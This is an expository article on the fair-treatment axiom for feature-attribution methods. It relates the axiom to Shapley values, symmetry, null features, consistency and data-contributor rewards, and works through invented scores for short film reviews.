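# The fair-treatment axiom for attribution methods: when a more relevant feature must receive at least as much credit

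## Attribution as the division of a score among features

An attribution method explains the output of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the parts of the input. For example, if a classifier scores a film review for the label "positive", the method assigns each word a share of that score. Researchers compare such methods partly by axioms, which are conditions that a method should meet on every input. The fair-treatment axiom requires that if one word adds at least as much to the score as another, whatever other words are present, it receives at least as much credit. "Fair" here refers to how credit is divided among the parts of an input, not to discrimination between groups of people.

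Most of the vocabulary comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how the members of a group can divide what they earn together.

### One input, one score

Attribution in this sense is local: it concerns a single prediction, not the model's general behaviour. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) introduces the idea with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. A feature's coefficient is the same for every input. Multiplying it by the feature's value in one input gives the feature's contribution to that input's score. Even this simple case assumes zero as the point of comparison for the feature's value, which may be a poor choice.

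A deep network has no such list of products. It performs too many operations for anyone to read a feature's role from the parameters, and its inputs interact. For example, "not" can reverse the effect of "good". But anyone who can run the network can feed it altered versions of the input and observe the score, which is usually the score for a single class, such as the probability of "positive". In *Fair and Efficient Alternatives to Shapley-Based Attribution Methods*, Condevaux, Harispe and Mussard (2022) study the problem in this form for images and texts.

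The result is one signed number per feature, positive for credit and negative for blame. A large credit for a word is a fact about this classifier and this review. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn against reading it as a causal claim, which would need further assumptions about how the data were generated.

### Masking and the value function

A feature is any part of the input that receives credit, such as a word, an image region, or a column of a table. A coalition is a set S of features that stay in the input while the method masks the others. The value function v gives the model's score v(S) for each coalition. N is the set of all features, so v(N) is the score of the full input.

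Classifiers take complete inputs, so defining a value function requires first deciding what it means for a feature to be absent. For text, the obvious choice is deletion. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) writes a mask as a string of zeros and ones, one digit per word, and passes only the words marked 1 to the classifier. In an image, removed pixels must be replaced with something. In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) keep the pixels in S, replace the rest with a fixed baseline, and record the classifier's raw score for one chosen class. The class stays the same for every coalition, even when the classifier would give the masked image a different label.

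Image features are often larger than pixels. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) lists superpixels (small areas of similar colour), patches, object proposals and masks that follow an object's outline. An experiment in *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) divides a picture into 247 regions by colour and position. The average of 50 randomly chosen images fills each masked region, and v(S) is the probability that the model still classifies the picture correctly. A different filling would give different scores, and therefore different credits.

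A classifier returns some probability even for a blank review, so the empty coalition does not automatically score zero. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the usual remedy, which is to subtract the baseline prediction from every score. Then v(∅) = 0, and the quantity to divide among the features is the change from the baseline to the actual prediction. If a blank review gets 0.15 and the full review gets 0.95, the amount to divide is 0.80.

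Take a review that consists of the words "truly", "moving" and "film". The scores below are invented, with the baseline already subtracted.

| Words kept | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| truly | 0.1 |
| moving | 0.4 |
| film | 0 |
| truly, moving | 0.7 |
| truly, film | 0.1 |
| moving, film | 0.5 |
| truly, moving, film | 0.8 |

The marginal contribution of a feature i to a coalition S that lacks it is v(S∪{i}) − v(S), the change in the score when i is added. It depends on which features S already contains. "Truly" adds 0.1 to an empty review and 0.3 to "moving", as expected of a word that mostly strengthens others. "Film" adds nothing to an empty review or to "truly", but it adds 0.1 once "moving" is present.

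Marginal contributions can also be negative. In a controlled experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues put a red marker on every dog image and some of the cat images, which made it a cue for dogs. The marker can lower the cat score of a complete cat picture even though the classifier still predicts "cat".

### The Shapley value

Each word has several marginal contributions, so an attribution method must specify which of them count. One option is to credit each word with the score it gets alone. For the review, this gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0, which add up to 0.5 and leave 0.3 of the full score unassigned. Another option, called occlusion, is to mask one word at a time and credit it with the resulting drop from the full score. This gives 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1, which add up to 1.1, more than the full score of 0.8. The first calculation omits the joint effect of "truly" and "moving", and the second counts it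 twice.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, averages a feature's marginal contributions over all coalitions. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. To settle one employee's pay, compare the profit with and without that person for every possible set of colleagues, and take a weighted average of the differences. For n features the formula is

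φᵢ(v) = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S∪{i}) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of features in S. The factor with the factorials looks arbitrary but has a simple reading. Add the features to an empty input one by one, in a random order; the factor is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i. With three features it equals 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of the two others. In the sums below the coalitions stand in that order, with the single words in the order of the table.

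- truly: 1/3 · 0.1 + 1/6 · (0.7 − 0.4) + 1/6 · (0.1 − 0) + 1/3 · (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.20
- moving: 1/3 · 0.4 + 1/6 · (0.7 − 0.1) + 1/6 · (0.5 − 0) + 1/3 · (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.55
- film: 1/3 · 0 + 1/6 · (0.1 − 0.1) + 1/6 · (0.5 − 0.4) + 1/3 · (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.05

The three credits add up to 0.8 exactly. The reason is easier to see from the orders themselves.

| Order of arrival | truly adds | moving adds | film adds | Sum |
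|---|---|---|---|---|
| truly, moving, film | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| truly, film, moving | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 |
| moving, truly, film | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| moving, film, truly | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| film, truly, moving | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 |
| film, moving, truly | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

In every row, the score rises from 0 to 0.8, and each increase is credited to the word just added. The credits in each row therefore sum to 0.8, and so do their averages across the rows. Acharya and de Raaij (2026) prove the general case in the same way in *Feature Attribution*, a set of Harvard lecture notes.

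They also ask why one should average over orders instead of giving every coalition the same weight. Averaging over orders gives each coalition size the same total weight, from the empty input to the nearly complete one. Equal weight per coalition, which defines a rival rule called the Banzhaf value, puts nearly all the weight on coalitions of about half the features because these are the most numerous. The two averages agree in the three-word review, but they can differ when three or more features interact.

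Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires a score for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions of n features, as Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) note in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. That means eight scores for three words and more than 10⁷⁴ for the picture with 247 regions. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* therefore relies on an estimate from 50,000 samples, and collecting 1,000 of them took about an hour. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, instead reduce the computation by building a substitute value function from the network's attention weights, the internal numbers that govern how much each word or patch draws on the others. The resulting credits describe the model only to the extent that the substitute matches the model's behavior.

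### Four axioms and one rule

The usual argument for the Shapley value rests on four axioms.

- Efficiency: the credits add up to v(N).
- Equal treatment, often called symmetry: two features that are interchangeable in every coalition get equal credit.
- The null-feature axiom: a feature whose marginal contribution is zero in every coalition gets zero credit.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its credits are the same weighted sum of theirs.

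Together they single out the Shapley value, and no other rule satisfies all four. Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof, which is short enough to run on the example. For any non-empty set T of features, let u_T be the value function that scores 1 when all of T is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside T never change the score of u_T, so the null-feature axiom gives them zero. Those inside T are interchangeable, so equal treatment and efficiency give each of them 1/|T|. Every value function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of such pieces in exactly one way, and linearity then fixes all the credits. The review breaks up as follows:

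v = 0.1 · u(truly) + 0.4 · u(moving) + 0.2 · u(truly, moving) + 0.1 · u(moving, film)

"Truly" receives its own 0.1 plus half of the 0.2 that it adds jointly with "moving", for a total of 0.20. "Moving" receives 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.55. "Film" receives 0.05, which is half of the last piece.

Shapley needed only three axioms. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, his efficiency axiom requires the credits within any set T to add up to v(T) whenever features outside T do not affect any score. Applying this to T with and without a null feature shows that the null feature's credit must be zero.

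Some of the four conditions are more widely accepted than others. Efficiency separates the Shapley value from occlusion and from scoring each feature alone. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), both simpler techniques satisfy the other three conditions, and whether a user should want efficiency may depend on the purpose. A user needs efficiency to divide a score, but could do without it when only trying to find out which word matters most.

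Acharya and de Raaij find linearity harder to argue for than equal treatment or the null-feature axiom, since a reasonable rule might well lack it. In *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) construct a case where linearity leads to a bad ranking. They judge a ranking by adding features from the top down and summing the scores after each addition, so a good ranking raises the score early. The Shapley ranking is the best possible for each of their two value functions on four features, but the worst possible for the sum of the two functions. The case is artificial, but a random search found it immediately, so such cases are probably not rare.

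Rankings matter because people tend to read attributions as rankings. Most readers of a heat map look for the brightest spot and don't care whether a region received 0.20 or 0.22. Attribution methods often disagree on rankings. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical orderings would give 1).

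Apart from linearity, the axioms barely restrict how a method ranks features. Efficiency constrains only the total. Equal treatment compares two features only when they are interchangeable, and no two words of the review are. None of the words is a null feature either. A rule could therefore follow the Shapley value on every other input, swap the credits of "moving" and "film" on this one, and still satisfy all three conditions. Fair treatment forbids the swap, because "moving" adds more than "film" both to the empty review and to "truly". Liu and colleagues list fair treatment, efficiency and symmetry among the properties of FESP, a rule that Condevaux and colleagues proposed as an alternative to the Shapley value and that needs less computation.

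## The relevance order between features and the fair-treatment axiom

The relevance order extends the comparison between "moving" and "film" to any pair of features. Feature i is at least as relevant as feature j if

v(S∪{i}) ≥ v(S∪{j}) for every coalition S ⊆ N∖{i, j}

Each comparison uses a coalition S that contains neither i nor j, and compares the score after adding i with the score after adding j. Subtracting v(S) from both sides of v(S∪{i}) ≥ v(S∪{j}) gives v(S∪{i}) − v(S) ≥ v(S∪{j}) − v(S), so comparing scores is the same as comparing marginal contributions.

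Coalitions that already contain one of the two features need no separate check. Adding i when j is present changes the score by v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{j}), and adding j when i is present changes it by v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{i}). Both differences have the same first term, so the first is at least as large as the second exactly when v(S∪{i}) ≥ v(S∪{j}), which is the original inequality.

With n features, each pair requires 2ⁿ⁻² comparisons. That makes two for the three-word review and 256 for a review of ten words.

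| Pair | Added to an empty review | Added to the third word |
|---|---|---|
| moving and truly | 0.4 > 0.1 | with "film": 0.5 > 0.1 |
| moving and film | 0.4 > 0 | with "truly": 0.7 > 0.1 |
| truly and film | 0.1 > 0 | with "moving": 0.7 > 0.5 |

All six comparisons are consistent with the order "moving", "truly", "film", from most to least relevant, and so are the Shapley credits of 0.55, 0.20 and 0.05. But a single reversal would leave a pair unordered. If "moving, film" had scored 0.75 instead of 0.5, "film" would have added more to "moving" than "truly" does, and neither "truly" nor "film" would be at least as relevant as the other.

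### Why the order is transitive

If i is at least as relevant as j, and j is at least as relevant as k, then i is at least as relevant as k. *Large player classes and approximately weighted voting* (Einy and Haimanko, 2026) calls the corresponding relation for voting games "clearly transitive". The proof is short but requires an extra step for coalitions that contain j.

Take any coalition S that contains neither i nor k. If S does not contain j either, both assumptions apply to S directly:

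v(S∪{i}) ≥ v(S∪{j}) ≥ v(S∪{k})

If S does contain j, this chain is not available, because j cannot be added a second time. Write S as T∪{j}, where T contains none of the three features. The inequality to prove is then v(T∪{i,j}) ≥ v(T∪{j,k}), and the score of T∪{i,k} links the two sides:

v(T∪{i,j}) ≥ v(T∪{i,k}) ≥ v(T∪{j,k})

The first step compares j with k when each joins T∪{i}, and the second compares i with j when each joins T∪{k}. In the review, T is empty, and the values in the chain fall from 0.7 for "truly, moving" to 0.5 for "moving, film" and 0.1 for "truly, film". The middle row of the table therefore follows from the other two.

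Every feature is also at least as relevant as itself, which makes the relation a preorder. Two different features can tie, meaning that each is at least as relevant as the other. Tied features are interchangeable in every coalition.

### Pairs with no order

Some pairs are incomparable. Take a second review, "not boring, funny", again with invented scores and with a baseline of 0.5 already subtracted.

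| Words kept | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −0.1 |
| boring | −0.3 |
| funny | 0.3 |
| not, boring | 0.2 |
| not, funny | −0.3 |
| boring, funny | 0 |
| not, boring, funny | 0.4 |

"Funny" scores higher than "not" when each stands alone, but lower when each is next to "boring", because "not boring" gets 0.2 and "boring, funny" gets 0. The two are therefore incomparable, and so are the other two pairs. "Not" and "funny" both score higher than "boring" when each word stands alone, but "not" scores lower than "boring" next to "funny", and "funny" scores lower than "boring" next to "not".

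The fair-treatment axiom therefore places no condition on the credits for this review. The Shapley value gives about 0.18 to "funny", 0.13 to "boring" and 0.08 to "not", but a method that reversed this ranking would also satisfy the axiom.

Features i and j are incomparable exactly when replacing i with j lowers the score of some coalition that contains i but not j, and replacing j with i lowers the score of some coalition that contains j but not i. Here, replacing "funny" with "not" lowers the score of "funny" alone from 0.3 to −0.1, and replacing "not" with "funny" lowers the score of "not, boring" from 0.2 to 0.

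This exchange test comes from the study of simple games, a model of voting in which each coalition either wins or loses and adding members never turns a win into a loss. *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* (2008) states that all voters in such a game are comparable exactly when no exchange of two voters between two winning coalitions can make both lose. It also states that a simple game with three or fewer voters has no incomparable pair. With three voters i, j and k, i and j could be incomparable only if one of them, say i, wins alone while j loses alone, and j wins with k while i loses with k. This is impossible because if i wins alone, i also wins with k.

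A conflict can arise with only four voters. Suppose a coalition wins if it contains both 1 and 2, or both 3 and 4. Voter 2 then wins when joined by voter 1 but not by voter 3, while voter 4 wins when joined by voter 3 but not by voter 1. Three features are enough for a conflict in text classification, because a classifier's score can take more than two values and can fall when a word is added.

Some value functions make every pair of features comparable. In a weighted voting game, each voter has a number of votes, and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. Replacing a voter with one who has at least as many votes cannot turn a win into a loss, so every weighted game is "complete", the term *Growth of Dimension in Complete Simple Games* (2016) uses for a game without incomparable pairs. Not every complete game is weighted, since Einy and Haimanko cite some that no assignment of votes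 can reproduce. The reasoning for weighted games also applies to a text classifier that adds up one fixed weight per word and converts the sum into a probability that rises with it. Its relevance order is the order of the weights.

An attribution method gives every feature a number, so it ranks even features that the relevance order leaves incomparable. *Desirability and social rankings* (2024) studies how to extend a partial order of voters to a full ranking, using rules that agree with the partial order wherever one voter is strictly ahead and meet further axioms that settle the remaining pairs. An attribution method that satisfies fair treatment likewise needs some other principle to rank "not" against "funny".

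### The weak and the strict axiom

Let cᵢ(v) be the credit that a method gives to feature i under the value function v. Fair treatment requires the following for every pair of features:

if v(S∪{i}) ≥ v(S∪{j}) for every S ⊆ N∖{i, j}, then cᵢ(v) ≥ cⱼ(v)

Béal, Rémila and Solal (2017), in *Coalitional desirability and the equal division value*, state the axiom in this form and call it "desirability". It compares two features of the same input under the same value function. It doesn't restrict the size of the gap between their credits or the total credit. For the three-word review, credits of 100 for "moving", −5 for "film" and 2 for the remaining word would satisfy the axiom, although efficiency would rule them out.

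Strict fair treatment also requires that cᵢ(v) > cⱼ(v) whenever i is at least as relevant as j and v(B∪{i}) > v(B∪{j}) for at least one coalition B that contains neither feature.

Equal division uses only the full score and gives each feature v(N)/n, which is about 0.267 per word in the three-word review. It satisfies the weak axiom for every input, because equal credits always satisfy "at least as much". It violates the strict axiom, because "moving" adds more than "film" in both comparisons but receives the same credit.

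Many rules fall between equal division and the Shapley value, sharing credit among features to different degrees. Malawski (2012), in *"Procedural" values for cooperative games*, describes a family of them in which features are added in random order and a share of each feature's marginal contribution is credited to the features added before it. If that share is zero, the result is the Shapley value. If each marginal contribution is credited entirely to the first feature added, the result is equal division, because each feature is equally likely to be first. Malawski shows that every rule in the family satisfies the weak axiom.

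Under one of these rules, each newcomer shares its contribution equally with the feature that arrived just before it, which yields the average of the Shapley value and equal division. In the review, "moving" then gets 0.41, "truly" 0.23 and "film" 0.16. The order stays the same, but the gap between "moving" and "film" shrinks from 0.50 to 0.25. The weak axiom prevents reversals but allows any amount of levelling. The strict axiom also forbids complete levelling, but a method could still satisfy it with gaps too small to see on a heat map.

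Both versions compare single features, though a phrase or a cluster of image regions can also matter as a unit. Béal and colleagues consider an axiom for groups, under which a group that adds at least as much as another, separate group must receive at least as much total credit. They prove that no efficient rule satisfies it when there are three or more features.

A small example shows the conflict. Suppose each of three features scores 0.5 alone, any two score 0.4 together, and all three score 0.6. The features are interchangeable, and the group axiom includes fair treatment as the case of one-member groups, so they must receive equal credit, which efficiency sets at 0.2 each. But one feature alone scores more than the other two together, so the group axiom also requires its credit of 0.2 to be at least their combined 0.4, which is impossible.

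Comparing groups by their averages per member instead of their totals removes the contradiction. However, Béal and colleagues show that, for three or more features, the only efficient and additive rule (additivity is linearity for plain sums) that satisfies this version of the principle is equal division, which gives every feature the same credit regardless of its relevance.

### Strict desirability as a rule for paying data contributors

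The weakness of the non-strict axiom matters more when credit determines a reward. In collaborative machine learning, several parties, such as hospitals or archives, pool their data to train a model. The parties take the place of features, and v(S) is the quality of the model trained on the data of the parties in S. Each party is rewarded with a model. Because a model can be copied, every party could receive the best one, and the rewards need not add up to v(N). This would satisfy the non-strict axiom, but a party that supplied almost nothing would receive the same model as the party that supplied most of the useful data.

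*A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) adopts a set of conditions from Sim and colleagues that includes strict desirability. Under strict desirability, party i must get a better model than party j if i's data are at least as useful as j's in every combination and more useful in at least one. A symmetry condition covers parties whose data are interchangeable, and the two conditions together amount to strict fair treatment.

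Sim and colleagues set the rewards with a scaled Shapley value:

rᵢ = (φᵢ / φ*)^ρ · v(N)

Here φᵢ is party i's Shapley value, φ* is the largest Shapley value, and ρ is a number from 0 to 1. The party with the largest Shapley value always receives a model worth v(N). A party with half that Shapley value receives a model worth half of v(N) when ρ = 1 and about 71% of v(N) when ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0 every party receives a model worth v(N), so strict desirability holds only for positive ρ.

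The argument that the Shapley value respects the strict order pairs each order of arrival in which i comes before j with the order obtained by swapping the two. In the first order i joins some coalition S, and in the second j joins the same S, so i adds at least as much as j in the earlier position. In the later position, with S now denoting the other features already present, both features bring the score to v(S∪{i,j}), but i starts from v(S∪{j}), which is no higher than j's starting point v(S∪{i}). So i adds at least as much there too. Averaging over all such pairs gives i at least as much credit as j, and strictly more if any comparison is strict.

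Filter and colleagues use the same pairing for a version of the Shapley value that measures gains as ratios. Raising a model's accuracy from 10% to 20% counts as a gain of 1, while raising it from 50% to 60% counts as 0.2. Their proof assumes that every party's data are worth something alone, which isn't necessary when gains are measured as differences. Suppose party A's data are worth 1, party B's are worth 0, and the two together are worth 2. The ratio formula counts any contribution to a worthless coalition as zero, so A gets no credit whether it joins first or second. B gets credit for doubling the value of A's model and receives the full reward, even though A's data are more useful.

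Strict desirability can also conflict with other ideas of fairness. In *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources*, Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025) add a condition called balanced reciprocity, which requires any two parties to gain equally from each other's participation. To accommodate this condition, they weaken strict desirability so that a party's advantage counts only if it appears when at least one other party is present.

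An example with three hospitals shows why. Hospital A's data alone give a model worth 3, and B's and C's alone give models worth 2 each. Any two hospitals' data together give a model worth 4, and adding the third hospital's data doesn't increase that value because the data overlap. At least one member of every coalition must receive the full model.

- A and C: both must gain equally over working alone, so A gets 4 and C gets 3.
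- B and C: both get 4.
- All three: A's gain from B joining is A's reward minus 4, and B's gain from A joining is B's reward minus 4.

Balanced reciprocity makes these last two gains equal, so A and B must receive the same reward. But A alone is worth more than B alone, and A with C is worth exactly as much as B with C, so the original strict desirability would require A to receive a better model than B. No reward scheme can meet both conditions in this case.

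### From voting games to attribution

The mathematician J. R. Isbell introduced the comparison in 1958 to study voting. He considered one voter at least as desirable as another if every group that would win with the second would also win with the first. This is the relevance order when a win is scored as 1 and a loss as 0. "Desirable" here means desirable as an ally, and *Enumeration of weighted games with minimum and an analysis of voting power* (2013) still describes one player as more desirable than another "as a coalition partner".

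Michael Maschler and Bezalel Peleg generalised the relation in 1966. Béal and colleagues also credit them with the axiom, which turns a comparison of players into a condition on their payoffs. Malawski calls a rule "locally monotonic" if it satisfies this condition, and *The cost of getting local monotonicity* uses the same name for power indices, which measure the influence of voters. The word "local" fits because the axiom compares players' payoffs within one game, while other monotonicity conditions compare a player's payoff across two games.

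The name "fair treatment" comes from Radzik and Driessen's *On a family of values for TU-games generalizing the Shapley value* (2013), which studies efficient, symmetric and linear rules. Their *Socially acceptable values for cooperative TU games* uses the older name, desirability, for one of two properties that together guarantee that productive players receive at least as much as unproductive ones.

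Condevaux and colleagues introduced the axiom to attribution for image and text classifiers in 2022, and the "Fair" in FESP refers to it. One of them, Stéphane Mussard, later co-wrote *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026), which uses the word in its more familiar sense. That paper measures whether a classifier's outcomes or error rates differ between groups such as men and women, then divides the gap among the features. An attribution method can satisfy the fair-treatment axiom even when the classifier it explains has such a gap.

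## Fair treatment compared with symmetry, the null-feature axiom and consistency

Fair treatment implies equal treatment. If features i and j are interchangeable, each is at least as relevant as the other. The axiom then gives both cᵢ(v) ≥ cⱼ(v) and cⱼ(v) ≥ cᵢ(v), so the two credits are equal.

The converse fails, even for rules that are efficient and linear. Take the rule

cᵢ(v) = 2v(N)/n − φᵢ(v)

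where φᵢ is the Shapley value. Interchangeable features have the same Shapley value, so they get the same credit, and the credits add up to 2v(N) − v(N) = v(N). Yet the rule turns every Shapley ranking upside down. In the review "truly moving film" it gives about 0.48 to "film", 0.33 to "truly" and −0.02 to "moving", although "moving" is the most relevant word and "film" the least.

Casajus and Huettner (2013), in *Null players, solidarity, and the egalitarian Shapley values*, single out the mixtures of the Shapley value and equal division by changing two of Shapley's axioms. They replace the null-feature axiom with a weaker condition, that a null feature must get at least zero whenever v(N) is at least zero, and they replace equal treatment with fair treatment. They need the second change because the upside-down rule gives a null feature 2v(N)/n, which meets the weaker condition, so equal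 treatment would not have excluded it.

Besides equal treatment, "symmetry" can mean that renaming the features only renames the credits. Fair treatment does not imply this second property. Consider a rule that uses equal division when the first word of the review has a positive score on its own, and the Shapley value otherwise. The rule satisfies fair treatment because, on any given input, it gives the same credits as one of two rules that satisfy it. But its credits depend on which word is numbered first. Liu and colleagues list both symmetry and fair treatment as properties of FESP, and symmetry is redundant there only if it means equal treatment.

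### What a null feature receives

Fair treatment does not imply the null-feature axiom, because equal division satisfies the first but gives null features the same share as all others.

It does restrict a null feature's credit when adding features never lowers the score. Let k be a null feature and i any other feature. For every coalition S containing neither,

v(S∪{i}) ≥ v(S) = v(S∪{k})

The inequality holds because adding i cannot lower the score, and the equality holds because adding k does not change it. Feature i is therefore at least as relevant as k, so k gets no more credit than i. If the rule is also efficient, k gets at most v(N)/n, the amount it gets under equal division, because the lowest credit cannot exceed the average.

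The proof uses only the marginal contributions of i, so it still works for a single feature when others can lower the score. A feature that never lowers the score gets at least as much credit as a null feature, and one that never raises it gets at most as much. A feature that sometimes raises the score and sometimes lowers it is incomparable with a null feature. This is true of every word in "not boring, funny", so fair treatment would not determine whether a null word in that review should get more or less credit than the others.

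There is no lower limit. In a five-word review, again with invented scores, any one of "superb", "brilliant" and "wonderful" brings the score to 0.8, and the other two then add nothing. "Funny" adds 0.04 to every coalition and "film" is a null feature, so the full score is 0.84.

| | Shapley value | Equal division | Equal surplus value | ESENSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb, brilliant, wonderful (each) | 0.267 | 0.168 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
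| funny | 0.04 | 0.168 | −0.28 | −0.06 |
| film | 0 | 0.168 | −0.32 | 0 |

The equal surplus value gives each word the score it gets on its own, plus an equal share of whatever is left of the total score after subtracting all these individual scores. Here the individual scores add up to 2.44, which leaves −1.60, so each word loses 0.32. "Film" gets the lowest credit, as fair treatment requires, but that credit is a large negative one, −0.32, even though the word has no effect on the score.

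In *ESENSC*, Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026) object to this kind of result and propose the rule in the last column. It averages a feature's score alone with its occlusion credit, then spreads the remainder equally over the features for which either number is nonzero. This brings "film" back to 0, as the null-feature axiom requires. But the remainder is −0.40, and "funny" receives a quarter of it while "film" receives none. This violates fair treatment, because "funny" ends up at −0.06, below a word that never matters, even though adding "funny" raises the score of every coalition.

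Whether a null feature must get exactly zero credit is not fully settled. Dimitrov and Sun report that an experiment by de Clippel and Rozen (2022) on how people divide joint gains found strong evidence for symmetry and additivity but none for the null-player property. People may well want to give something to a person who contributed nothing. This motive doesn't apply to words, which gain nothing from credit, so the case for the null-feature axiom is probably stronger in attribution than in dividing money.

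### Consistency compares two models

H. Peyton Young introduced consistency in 1985 under the name "strong monotonicity". It concerns one feature i and two value functions v and v′:

if v′(S∪{i}) − v′(S) ≥ v(S∪{i}) − v(S) for every S ⊆ N∖{i}, then cᵢ(v′) ≥ cᵢ(v)

Suppose a developer retrains a classifier, and "moving" now adds at least as much to every coalition as it did before. Consistency rules out a drop in the credit of "moving". Fair treatment only compares different features within the same version of the classifier, such as "moving" and "truly", and consistency does not cover that comparison.

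Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and consistency. His conditions do not include linearity or the null-feature axiom. Besner (2019), in *Parallel axiomatizations of weighted and multiweighted Shapley values, random order values*, points out that the proof needs only marginality, a weaker condition that follows from applying consistency in both directions. Marginality requires that a feature receive the same credit under two value functions if its marginal contributions are the same under both.

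The null-feature axiom follows first. Under a value function that is zero everywhere, all features are interchangeable, so equal treatment and efficiency give each of them zero. A null feature has the same marginal contributions under any value function where it is null as it does under the zero function, so it always gets zero.

The rest of the proof uses the pieces u_T, which score 1 only when all of T is present. Removing a piece that does not involve feature i leaves i's marginal contributions unchanged, and therefore its credit too. The review "truly moving film" has four pieces. Removing the two that do not involve "truly" keeps its credit the same and leaves 0.1 · u(truly) + 0.2 · u(truly, moving), with a full score of 0.3. Here "film" is null and gets 0. The credit of "moving" does not depend on the piece u(truly), so it is the same as under 0.2 · u(truly, moving) alone, where the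 two words are interchangeable and get 0.1 each. By efficiency, "truly" gets the remaining 0.2, which is its Shapley value. The general proof repeats these steps, working up from value functions with few pieces to those with many. Features that belong to every piece are interchangeable, so they get equal shares of the credit that remains after the other features get theirs.

Consistency reached machine learning through *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, a widely used attribution method based on the Shapley value. The paper's three conditions are local accuracy (efficiency), missingness and consistency. Missingness gives zero credit to features that are absent from the original input, whereas the null-feature axiom concerns features that are present but never change the score. A follow-up on models that combine many decision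 trees, *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), reports that the existing attribution methods for such models met the other two conditions but violated consistency.

Consistency does not imply symmetry in Lundberg and Lee's setting, although they also claimed that it does and that symmetry is therefore redundant. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives as a counterexample a rule that removes the features in one fixed order and credits each with the drop in score it causes. If two features score 1 each alone and 3 together, the feature removed first gets 3 − 1 = 2 and the other gets 1 − 0 = 1, although the two are interchangeable. The credits always add up to the full score. Each credit is a single marginal contribution, so it cannot fall when the feature's marginal contributions rise. The rule therefore satisfies all three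 of Lundberg and Lee's conditions but violates symmetry.

The mistake affects the claim that SHAP's formula is the only possible one, which *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) still repeats without a symmetry axiom. The formula itself is unaffected, since the Shapley value satisfies symmetry. The mistake also wrongly implies that consistency and efficiency alone guarantee fair treatment, since the Shapley value satisfies it.

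### Rules that satisfy only one of the two

Weighted Shapley values are consistent but can violate fair treatment. They divide each piece u_T among the members of T in proportion to fixed weights instead of equally. In the two-word review "thumbs up", "up" scores 0.1 alone, "thumbs" scores 0, and the two together score 0.7, so "up" is more relevant. The pieces are 0.1 · u(up) and 0.6 · u(thumbs, up). If "thumbs" has weight 2 and "up" has weight 1, "thumbs" gets 0.4 and "up" gets 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The ordinary Shapley value gives "thumbs" 0.3 and "up" 0.4.

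Weighted Shapley values also satisfy consistency. They average a feature's marginal contributions over orders of arrival, but give some orders more weight. In the example, the order in which "up" comes first has probability 2/3. These probabilities don't depend on the scores, so higher marginal contributions cannot produce a lower average. Besner shows that positive weights guarantee a strictly higher credit when at least one marginal contribution rises and none falls. Nowak and Radzik (1995), in *On axiomatizations of the weighted Shapley values*, had already used Young's condition to characterise the weighted Shapley values.

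The equal surplus value has the opposite profile. It satisfies fair treatment because its equal shares cancel when one compares two features, leaving cᵢ(v) − cⱼ(v) = v({i}) − v({j}). If i is at least as relevant as j, this difference cannot be negative, because the relevance order includes the comparison at the empty coalition.

Consistency fails because a feature's share of the remainder depends on what the other features score alone. Suppose that in one model "superb" and "brilliant" score 0.4 each alone and 0.8 together, and "film" adds nothing. There is no remainder to share, so "film" gets 0. In a second model, either adjective alone brings the score to 0.8, adding the other changes nothing, and "film" adds 0.05 to every coalition. The words' individual scores now total 1.65, but the full score is 0.85, so the method subtracts about 0.27 from each word. "Film" adds more to every coalition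 in the second model than in the first, yet its credit falls from 0 to about −0.22.

By Young's theorem, the Shapley value is the only efficient rule that satisfies both equal treatment and consistency. Fair treatment implies equal treatment, so every other efficient rule violates fair treatment or consistency. A rule that isn't efficient can satisfy both, as occlusion does. Occlusion is consistent because each credit is a single marginal contribution, and it satisfies fair treatment because comparing two features' credits is one of the comparisons in the relevance order.

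### Social acceptability

Social acceptability is a weaker condition that applies only to the pieces u_T. Under u_T, each feature in T must get at least as much credit as each feature outside T, and each feature outside T must get at least zero. Driessen and Radzik prove that a rule satisfies this condition if it satisfies both fair treatment and monotonicity. By monotonicity they mean that every credit is at least zero when adding features never lowers the score. This differs from Young's strong monotonicity.

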